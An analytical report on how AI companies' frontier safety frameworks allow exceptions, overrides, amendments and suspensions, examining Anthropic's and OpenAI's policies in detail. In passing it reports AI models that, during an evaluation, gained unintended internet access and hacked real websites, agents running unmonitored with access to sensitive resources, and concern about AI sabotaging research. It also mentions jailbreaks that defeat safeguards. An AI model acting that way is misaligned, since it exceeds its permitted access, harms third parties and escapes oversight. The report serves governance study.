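# Exceptions, Overrides and Emergency Suspensions in AI Companies' Safety Commitments

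## What safety frameworks promise and how a promise can be set aside

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's policy on which safeguards or halts are required when its models have dangerous abilities. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These policies began as voluntary promises, and several set out circumstances in which the company may do less than it has promised.

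### A single if-then commitment

Most frameworks consist of if-then commitments. If a model can do X, then protections Y must be in place, and the company will delay the model until they are. The "if" describes a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives a detailed example. In it, a model reaches the threshold when it could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The person is a college graduate with perhaps $50,000 and six months but no deep expertise, and "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent.

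The "then" requires the company to offer the model only in ways that reliably defeat determined attempts to extract such advice. The company must also guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could run without the company's restrictions) so well that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them. A company that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can.

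Nobody can directly test whether a model would enable novices to build a weapon, because the experiment would have novices build one. Companies mostly give the model easier tasks, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on those is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well might be close to it or might have memorised similar questions. To allow for error, Anthropic's first policy said the company would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of how much computation goes into training. It also aimed to set the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Companies therefore use a good deal of judgment in deciding whether a commitment applies, even before anyone invokes an exception.

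### From one policy to twelve

In September 2023, METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities (then called ARC Evals), published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. Under METR's definition, a responsible scaling policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when continuing would be too dangerous. Anthropic published the first such policy that month, and OpenAI followed in December.

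The idea of publishing a safety framework spread through the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and explaining how it would keep its models below them. In the extreme, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not stay below the thresholds.

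That sentence has no competitor clause attached, meaning no provision that excuses a company because of what other developers do. But the full text, as copied in AGORA_PLACEHOLDER

The promise in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is absolute, but it applies to thresholds that each company sets for itself, with input from governments "as appropriate". The companies may also change these thresholds, since their approaches "may evolve" provided they publish their reasons. They may withhold details whose publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, though they should still share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

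The latest full count, in the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), lists twelve companies with a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, also counts at least twelve and adds that the number more than doubled during 2025. METR had already listed the same twelve in March, so that growth came early in the year, around the deadline for the French summit. By then, four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories. Six of the twenty, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, had still published nothing when METR compiled its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

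Not every framework includes a promise to stop. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight, although the Seoul text covers both. Five of the largest developers have since published fuller versions, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still judged that the frameworks have "weak teeth", partly because some don't make clear who has the authority to decide.

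### Six ways out

A hypothetical company has one rule: it will not sell a model past the weapons threshold until outside testers have spent thirty days trying to break the model's safeguards. That rule can stop binding the company in six ways.

- A written exception, or exception clause, is a provision drafted in advance that allows less than the rule normally requires. The company tests for only ten days, because its framework permits this once a rival has released an equally capable model.
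- An override is a decision by someone with authority to set a rule or a safety recommendation aside in a particular case. The safety team advises against release on day twelve, and the chief executive releases the model anyway.
- A suspension sets the rule aside for a time. During a wave of cyberattacks on hospitals, the board switches off the thirty-day rule for a month so that defenders can have the new model at once.
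- An amendment changes the text, so that the company needs no exception. On Monday the company publishes a new version with ten days in place of thirty, and on Tuesday it releases the model.
- A narrow reading leaves the text alone and shrinks what it covers. The company's lawyers conclude that a "preview" for two million subscribers is not a sale.
- In an open breach the company simply does what the rule forbids. It releases the model on day twelve and points to nothing in the framework that would allow it.

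The ways of setting aside a promise overlap in practice. For example, a framework can authorize the chief executive to override it, which makes the override a kind of exception too. Some are also much easier for outsiders to notice than others. An amendment usually leaves a new dated version, while a narrow reading may leave no public trace.

A company that suspends a safeguard continues its work without that protection. People also speak of a company "suspending" its training runs, but that is a pause, in which the company halts training, testing or release for safety reasons and keeps its protections in place.

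### Four questions, tried on an early clause

We can judge how careful any of these departures is by asking who may invoke it, on what conditions, whom they must tell, and what brings the rule back into force.

METR's 2023 proposal included a sample exception clause that the developer itself invokes. The developer must believe that the risks from other developers' continued scaling (building ever more capable systems) are unacceptably high, and it must have exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It must tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its scaling "is no longer safe". The clause does not require it to tell the public. The clause also sets no end date and requires no review. The developer is to keep working with governments on limits that would bind all developers, including itself, and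 the exception presumably lapses if they succeed.

Karnofsky, in the Carnegie Endowment primer, offers a much shorter version, in which a company may cease adhering to its commitments if someone who does not adhere to them is close to building more capable models. It has one condition, no duty to tell anyone and no end. It also releases the company from all its commitments rather than from the one that has become costly. (Karnofsky does point readers to METR's more detailed wording in a note.)

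### Why write an exception at all

The same worry about competition motivates both cases. If careful developers slow down and careless ones do not, the careless ones end up with the most capable models, and the promise may have increased the danger it was meant to reduce. A company that foresees this can refuse to promise anything, make a promise and later break it, or write an exception for this situation into the promise from the start.

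Political scientists have studied the third choice in trade agreements, where such provisions are called escape clauses. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled two countries that both gain from low trade barriers but are each tempted to raise their own. The countries play repeatedly, and domestic pressure for protection changes unpredictably from round to round. Occasionally it is so strong that a government will raise its barriers whatever it has signed. Without an escape clause, that defection brings retaliation and the agreement can collapse. An escape clause lets the government raise its barriers for one round, openly accept a penalty, and return to cooperation in the next with its reputation intact. Its partner tolerates this because it may want the same relief later.

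The clause's effect depends on the size of the penalty for using it, which Rosendorff and Milner call *k*. Above a certain ceiling, *K*, the penalty outweighs the benefit of using the clause, so nobody uses it and the first severe shock ends the agreement. If *k* is very low, governments use the clause instead of leaving, so the agreement never breaks, but they invoke the clause so often that the agreement produces little cooperation. Two identical countries bargaining in advance would choose the penalty that maximises the agreement's combined value to them, or *K* if that penalty would be higher than *K*.

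Trade history is consistent with the point about cost. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar trade treaty, a country that used the formal escape clause owed its partners compensation or faced retaliation. Governments invoked the clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the anti-dumping provisions, which require no compensation, more than two thousand times from 1970 on. They also pressed exporters into "voluntary" limits outside the formal rules. Negotiators eventually responded by banning those limits and making the formal clause less costly to use.

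An AI company's six ways out of a commitment are substitutes in much the same sense. A clause like METR's is hard to invoke because the company has to declare its own work unsafe. An amendment may require only a new version and an explanation, and amendments are common. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026, and Anthropic says it always meant the policy to be "a living document". Many revisions may be improvements. Still, a demanding exception clause will do little to constrain a company that can change the rule more easily than it can invoke the exception.

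The comparison with trade is imperfect in two ways. Under a trade agreement, a party that loses money when another uses an escape clause can demand compensation. A voluntary framework has no such party, so the penalty is mostly embarrassment, plus whatever staff, customers and governments choose to add. Suspending a safety commitment can also do permanent harm, because a company cannot recall stolen model weights the way a government can lower a tariff again the next year. Arms control may be a closer comparison. Rosendorff and Milner note that most of the major Soviet-American arms treaties had no clause for temporary escape, although some allowed withdrawal after notice. They argue that this is because leaders face fewer domestic surprises in arms control than in trade. AI companies face surprises constantly, which on that theory is a reason to expect escape clauses in their frameworks,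 but not a reason to think those clauses are safe.

The opposing worry is that an exception that is too easy to use makes the promise meaningless. A company could get credit for publishing a strict rule, then set it aside without consequence when it would have applied. In the later *A Domestic Political Economy of Package Treaties* (2024), Mosley and Rosendorff still hold that flexibility may help trade agreements last and attract more members, but the more often governments use it, the less everyone gains. They write that temporary protection "was not very successful" because it angered trading partners and delayed the adjustment it was supposed to allow time for. Governments accused one another of passing off ordinary protectionism as emergency relief, and the World Trade Organization's dispute body often agreed.

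An AI company could similarly use a competitor clause to disguise its real reason for setting aside a promise, since it usually judges for itself how dangerous its rivals' models are and how much risk its own would add. This added risk, measured against existing risks that include those from competitors' models, is called marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, regardless of what other developers do.

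## Emergency and competitor clauses in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Every version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has allowed the company to do less than it normally promises in some circumstances, and those circumstances have become less and less extreme. In 2023, Anthropic had in mind a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic has a duty to hold back a very capable model while it leads the field, but that duty ends once the company no longer believes its lead is significant.

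### From rogue states to careless competitors

The first version sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models that existed at the time. ASL-3 required stricter protections against misuse and theft for models with dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic (2026) explained that it left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it hoped to understand such models better by the time it needed the details. If a model reached a new level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to wait until they were.

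The 2023 policy made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a clearly bad actor (for example, a rogue state) scaling up its AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless someone stopped it. If AI would help in the defence, Anthropic could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions". It would do this only in consultation with government authorities, and would make its case to the public as far as possible.

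A rival would not have met that test just by being careless or by being ahead. The clause did not specify who at Anthropic would make the decision, and it had no provision for restoring the restrictions once the emergency was over.

Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 2.0 in October 2024. A footnote, which it kept in the 2025 versions, covered a much more likely case, in which another developer might pass a capability threshold, or be about to, without safeguards equivalent to Anthropic's, and so pose a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's own models would then add little to the risk, so it might decide to lower the safeguards it required of itself. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

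Suppose a rival releases a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and anyone can get around its filters. Under the 2023 clause, Anthropic could not have loosened its restrictions, because the rival is not a rogue state, catastrophe isn't imminent, and a less guarded Anthropic model would not help stop the rival. Under the 2024 footnote, Anthropic could have lowered its own safeguards against the same misuse. It would have had to lobby a government, but not consult one first. It would also have had to admit that AI in general had become dangerous, which is easier for a company than admitting that its own scaling is no longer safe, as in METR's sample clause. The footnote also had no end date.

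### Amending the policy instead

Anthropic never announced that it was using the emergency clause or the footnote. When a requirement gave it trouble, it usually changed the requirement.

In the first examples, which were small, Anthropic missed two requirements of its policy and then loosened both. When it published version 2.0, it listed a few ways it had fallen short of the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and the new policy extended the interval to six months. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the required sixfold safety buffer, and the new policy dropped the buffer. Anthropic had sensible reasons for the changes (the short interval produced rushed tests, and nobody knew how to measure the buffer with confidence) and judged the added risk minimal.

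In version 2.1 (March 2025), Anthropic withdrew its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It considered this needlessly complicated because dangerous capabilities do not emerge in distinct groups. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Version 2.2, of 14 May 2025, functioned more like an exception. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which specifies the kinds of thieves Anthropic must protect its model weights from. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer covered an employee with the skill and access to steal a model. Anthropic described this on its website as a minor revision to a footnote.

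Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4. It applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the weapons threshold, though it had not established that it had. The announcement of version 3.0 describes this as Anthropic's general practice in unclear cases.

The changelog reprinted in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons for leaving insiders out. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats all of a model's safeguards, than from theft, and the few employees capable of stealing a model did not change the risk much. For models that automate AI research, it was worried about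 the AI sabotaging work inside the company, which requires no theft.

The argument about weapons is reasonable if the thief keeps the model, but weaker if the thief leaks it, because a single employee who posts the weights online gives large numbers of people the unguarded access that Anthropic feared. The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic changed the definition of adequate security about a week before it first had to declare its security adequate. The amendment required a new version number and a paragraph of explanation, whereas getting the same relief from the competitor footnote would have required a reckless competitor, a public acknowledgement of the danger and a lobbying campaign.

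### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Versions 1 and 2 committed Anthropic to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable, whatever other developers did, although the footnote allowed an exception. Anthropic dropped this commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

Part of Anthropic's explanation is that risk proved hard to measure. It had expected that a model reaching a threshold would be a clear event that alerted governments and other companies. Instead, its models entered what it calls a zone of ambiguity. In biology, they now pass most of the tests the company can run quickly, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such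 studies finished. Anthropic added safeguards because of evidence like this, but the evidence didn't persuade anyone else.

Anthropic had also hoped that governments would be helping by the time it reached the most dangerous models, because it knew from the start that it probably could not meet the requirements for them alone. It says US federal policy has instead turned towards competitiveness and growth. The research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights, designed to withstand the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". One company could afford to meet the ASL-3 requirements, but might not be able to meet those for ASL-4 and ASL-5 at any price.

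Anthropic rejected the option of keeping the old structure and defining the higher levels so loosely that it would easily comply, because it considered this contrary to the spirit of the policy. Its main argument for the rewrite is that developers face a collective action problem, in which a careful developer that pauses leaves the lead to careless ones and loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

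For each capability threshold, the new policy therefore lists separately what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The two barely differ for the least advanced weapons threshold, where a model significantly helps people with a basic technical background. Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects these to satisfy the industry standard.

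The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is wide for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon. Anthropic thinks developers should be able to make a strong argument that even well-funded groups couldn't misuse or steal such a model, which would probably require RAND's second-highest security level. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to send policymakers recommendations on early detection.

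The industry standard for models that automate AI research covers malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, and Anthropic thinks it would require controls that apply even to the chief executive. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from its own standard in 2025, and now includes them only in this recommendation to the industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Its own plan for such models includes keeping comprehensive logs of AI development, using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models, and pursuing ambitious research into new forms of security.

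Anthropic sets out more detailed goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It publicly grades itself on these goals but doesn't treat them as firm commitments. It says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it is failing to reach it, and it keeps an archive of old goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, for instance, lists an automated system for finding jailbreaks that was due by January 2027 and finished in October 2026.

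### When Anthropic must still delay

The policy's strongest remaining promises are in Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors". The appendix covers three scenarios, and the first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
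| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up with them |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

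Older versions of the policy gave Anthropic a duty that it could escape by pointing to a reckless competitor. Appendix A reverses the burden of proof by making the duty itself depend on competitors. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, or strong evidence that every competitor that is close is careful. Companies guard their secrets, so it will often have neither. Anthropic concedes that it will frequently lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

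If Anthropic has a highly capable model in March, cannot show that the risk is contained, and has clear evidence that its nearest rival is a year behind, it must delay. If the rival then announces unexpected progress in June and Anthropic concludes that it has lost its lead, the duty to delay ends, even though Anthropic's model is no safer. A new duty arises only if Anthropic has strong evidence that all its close competitors can contain the risk. If it does not know how careful the rival is, or knows that the rival is careless, Appendix A does not require it to wait.

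This may be the right way to deal with careless rivals, but the commitment is weakest when a race is closest, which is also when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners. The duty lapses if Anthropic stops believing it has a lead, and Appendix A does not require the company to announce this.

In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it may still pause in other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The sentence confirms a freedom Anthropic already had and adds no obligation.

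The definition of "highly capable" matters a great deal, and Anthropic has revised it twice. In February, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The July definition is met if either Anthropic's models could replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if more computing power and better algorithms normally produce a ninefold gain each year, the gain at double speed would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

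The July revision also specifies that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. This reasoning is defensible, but the same definition determines both when the duty to delay applies and when outside review becomes compulsory, so a change in its wording can postpone both.

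### Who decides

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the dangers from its models and the safeguards against them, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve the report and make the final decision on any resulting plans for development and release. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the directors.

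If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Further requirements apply if Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly by pointing to what others are doing. The report must then also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The last requirement developed from the 2024 footnote.

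This exception has stronger safeguards than any other Anthropic has written. It names the people who must agree, including some who do not run the company. Its weakness is that executives need this extra approval only if their report relies on marginal risk, which a report that finds the absolute risk low does not need to do. The executives who approve that finding are the same ones who would have to share the decision if the report relied on marginal risk.

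An amendment also needs less agreement than the exception does. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. The Trust can block a Risk Report that relies heavily on a marginal risk argument, but it has no direct veto over an amendment that would make that argument unnecessary. Its power to elect directors gives it influence over both. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes judgment calls about what the policy means, so one employee has considerable influence over narrow readings of it.

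The policy does not require advance approval for temporary departures from ordinary safeguards. Once a Risk Report has described a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep to the description or to track noteworthy deviations and report them, generally in the next Risk Report. It also promises to make a strong attempt to ensure that ongoing changes do not significantly increase the risk, but this promise does not cover temporary changes. A report may leave out the thirty days before its publication, and the next may come six months later, so the public could learn of a suspension about seven months after it began.

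People inside the company might find out sooner. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. If Anthropic substantiates a staff report that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and may tell the public. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether its decisions were good. Separate compliance documents cover its duties to regulators.

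### The dispute over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer, had by then joined Anthropic and worked on the rewrite, which he defended in his own name. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might relax key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that many people had nevertheless read the policy as a promise to stop unilaterally, and that Anthropic bore responsibility for that impression.

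Critics replied that Anthropic's own staff had created the impression by describing the policy as binding. In October 2023, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, had published an essay, *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right*, which presented such policies as a better way to get AI companies to pause than a general moratorium. People who joined or supported Anthropic on that understanding had reason to feel misled when the company dropped the commitment.

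Both sides can find support in the old text. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable, but it puts the competitor exception in a footnote. Karnofsky is right that the warning was there, but Anthropic could have expected most people to remember the opening promise rather than the footnote.

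The collective-action argument is harder to judge, because it depends on what would happen if Anthropic paused. Anthropic assumes that other developers would continue at much the same speed. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Anthropic acknowledges there that its powerful models may help other developers advance faster, because they can train on its models' outputs, infer its methods from its products, or use its success to raise money. It considers it unclear whether this acceleration raises or lowers risk overall. If the effect is large, though, a pause by Anthropic would also slow its competitors somewhat, and would reduce safety less than the argument implies.

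The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, reached a mixed verdict on the rewrite, which does have both strengths and weaknesses. Risk Reports disclose far more than the old policy required, and Anthropic must now say openly when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models pose as much risk. Outsiders can use these disclosures to criticize Anthropic, but they can no longer hold it to a general promise to stop, because the new policy doesn't include one.

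The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, Anthropic or any other leading lab will redefine the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he thinks they do so too easily, especially when a decision is pending, and that they should sometimes honour a threshold even when they have come to think it silly. The 2025 insider amendment fits this objection well. He also credits Anthropic with good decisions so far about what to release.

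### What the Risk Reports have recorded

In its February report, Anthropic estimated both marginal and absolute risk, but it found absolute risk low enough that it did not need to rely on its competitors' behaviour. It rated the danger from automated research as very low, the dangers from sabotage by AI and from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and the danger from new kinds of these weapons as low but substantially uncertain. It also included several pages on the benefits of remaining a leading AI company, and said it might have to rely more on this argument as risks rose. As this was the first report, there were no earlier decisions to review.

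METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk from automated research. This does not mean the risk was high, but it matters for Anthropic's decisions because a low rating leaves approval with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

The second report, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), covers the company's activities up to 15 July. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (AI acting against its developers' intentions) from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty. A low rating still gives the company no reason to take the marginal risk route. Since April, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, but it had not done so for this one, as thezvi noted with some regret.

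According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that for eleven months Anthropic had run contractors' exchanges with its models without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Those filters are a central part of ASL-3. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025 and the gap ended before August 2026, so the eleven months almost certainly included the date in February when the company published its earlier report, which rated the risk from such weapons as very low.

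The practical danger may have been slight, since contractors are a much smaller group than the public and most of them presumably had no interest in pathogens. But the lapse was long, it affected a safeguard that Anthropic had activated with some publicity, and the public heard of it at least eleven months after it began. The August report also covers agents that ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. thezvi raises another incident, in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic found this only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI.

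Much of this looks like error rather than a decision to set a rule aside. The duty to report deviations covers both errors and decisions, which is useful for transparency. But the conditions and approvals in an exception clause don't help when a safeguard fails without anyone in charge noticing, so monitoring has to catch those failures.

Outside reviewers have seen more than the public has, on terms that Anthropic set. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), conducted for METR, covered part of the August report and used only Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. In a full external review under the policy, reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish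 what they like. Anthropic must arrange a full review on its own initiative only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions.

### The threshold in November 2026

Anthropic came close to that point in the autumn, while preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the company's prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own progress until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold for automated research. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on anything it had observed in current ones.

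METR had already calculated, from figures in the unredacted August report, that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. It considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR also thought that the public version of the report understated the acceleration. Because of redactions, METR could not share some of the evidence, including Anthropic's forecasts for future models, so the public has no good way to check the determination.

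The consequences of the determination are not entirely clear. Appendix A applies when Anthropic has a highly capable model or will have one imminently. But a company can meet the threshold through its pace of progress even if none of its models has crossed it. A day before the filing, Anthropic had published its assessment, which it held with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. An expected future model might well count as imminent. Even then, Anthropic would have a duty to delay only if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all the competitors close to one were careful. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

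On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with the technology (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation to slow the most advanced AI development and describes Anthropic's own measures as voluntary first steps in that direction.

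The pause is narrower than a delay under Appendix A could be, because a strict reading of the first scenario would have Anthropic hold back development as well as release until it could argue strongly that the risk was contained. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Anthropic presents its measures as voluntary, so it can resume releases when it chooses, without having to show that any condition in the policy has been met.

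## OpenAI's competitor clause and the power to overrule its safety advisers

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published on 15 April 2025, added a competitor clause. The clause has clearer conditions than Anthropic's 2024 footnote, including that OpenAI must tell the public. But the chief executive can overrule the safety advisers who assess the company's safeguards, and OpenAI has easier ways than the clause to take a rival's behaviour into account.

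### The rule behind the exception

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Each kind of capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.

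OpenAI promises not to release a model rated High in capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical also needs such safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release cannot bring an OpenAI model back below it. The release can only affect the safeguards OpenAI must apply to a model that reaches the threshold.

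### Four conditions

Section 4.3 of the framework applies when another developer might "develop or release" a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires "in that capability area". This is narrower than Karnofsky's short version, which released a company from all its commitments. For example, a rival's poorly safeguarded biology model would not excuse weaker protection against hacking. However, the rival's model does not have to be as capable as OpenAI's. Read literally, the clause could let OpenAI cite a rival's High model to justify lighter safeguards on its own Critical one, although the condition about overall risk ought to rule that out.

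The clause first requires OpenAI to "rigorously confirm" that the scenario has occurred. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's post announcing the new version, says the company would confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed. OpenAI itself would decide whether either test was met. The second is slightly stricter because a poorly guarded model might change the risks little if only a few hundred people can use it.

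OpenAI can get good evidence about a model that a rival has released by running its own capability tests and having specialists try to defeat the safeguards. If the rival has developed the model but not released it, OpenAI has to rely on the rival's statements, leaks and whatever a government chooses to share. It is hard to see how these could rigorously confirm that internal safeguards are missing. The announcement mentions only releases, so the two documents, published on the same day, differ on what triggers the clause.

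OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment. Outsiders can easily check whether it has done so, but the statement could be very short, because OpenAI need not name the rival or list the safeguards it has changed. The announcement implies that the acknowledgement would come before the adjustment, but the framework sets no deadline. Unlike METR's sample clause and Anthropic's footnote, OpenAI's clause does not require it to admit to any danger.

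Under the third condition, OpenAI must assess that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Suppose a rival's model creates a 4 percent chance of severe harm each year, and OpenAI's model would add 0.1 percentage points with full safeguards or 0.5 with lighter ones. The adjustment would make OpenAI's contribution five times as large but raise the total risk only from 4.1 to 4.5 percent, an increase of about a tenth. The framework gives no threshold for deciding whether that increase is meaningful.

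Good evidence on this would include tests of what the same attackers could achieve with each model, and an estimate of how many more people would have access to dangerous help. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but may summarise or redact it. The clause does not require anyone outside the company to check the assessment.

Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and share information to validate this. The clause does not specify who should receive the information. It is also unclear how to compare two sets of safeguards, because one company might be better at refusing dangerous requests and the other at catching the users who make them. The framework's appendix lists only illustrative measures, such as the resources testers need to defeat a safeguard and how quickly the company fixes newly discovered weaknesses. In the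 forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic called the standard for High models "super vague".

OpenAI could make this condition more concrete by running its own safety tests on a rival's model. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new model Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that used jailbreaks to seek help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rival's score on the same tests would let outsiders compare the models, although OpenAI would have designed the tests.

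Even a precise comparison would not guarantee much protection, because if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI can satisfy the fourth condition with very weak ones. Only the third condition could then prevent a large reduction in OpenAI's safeguards.

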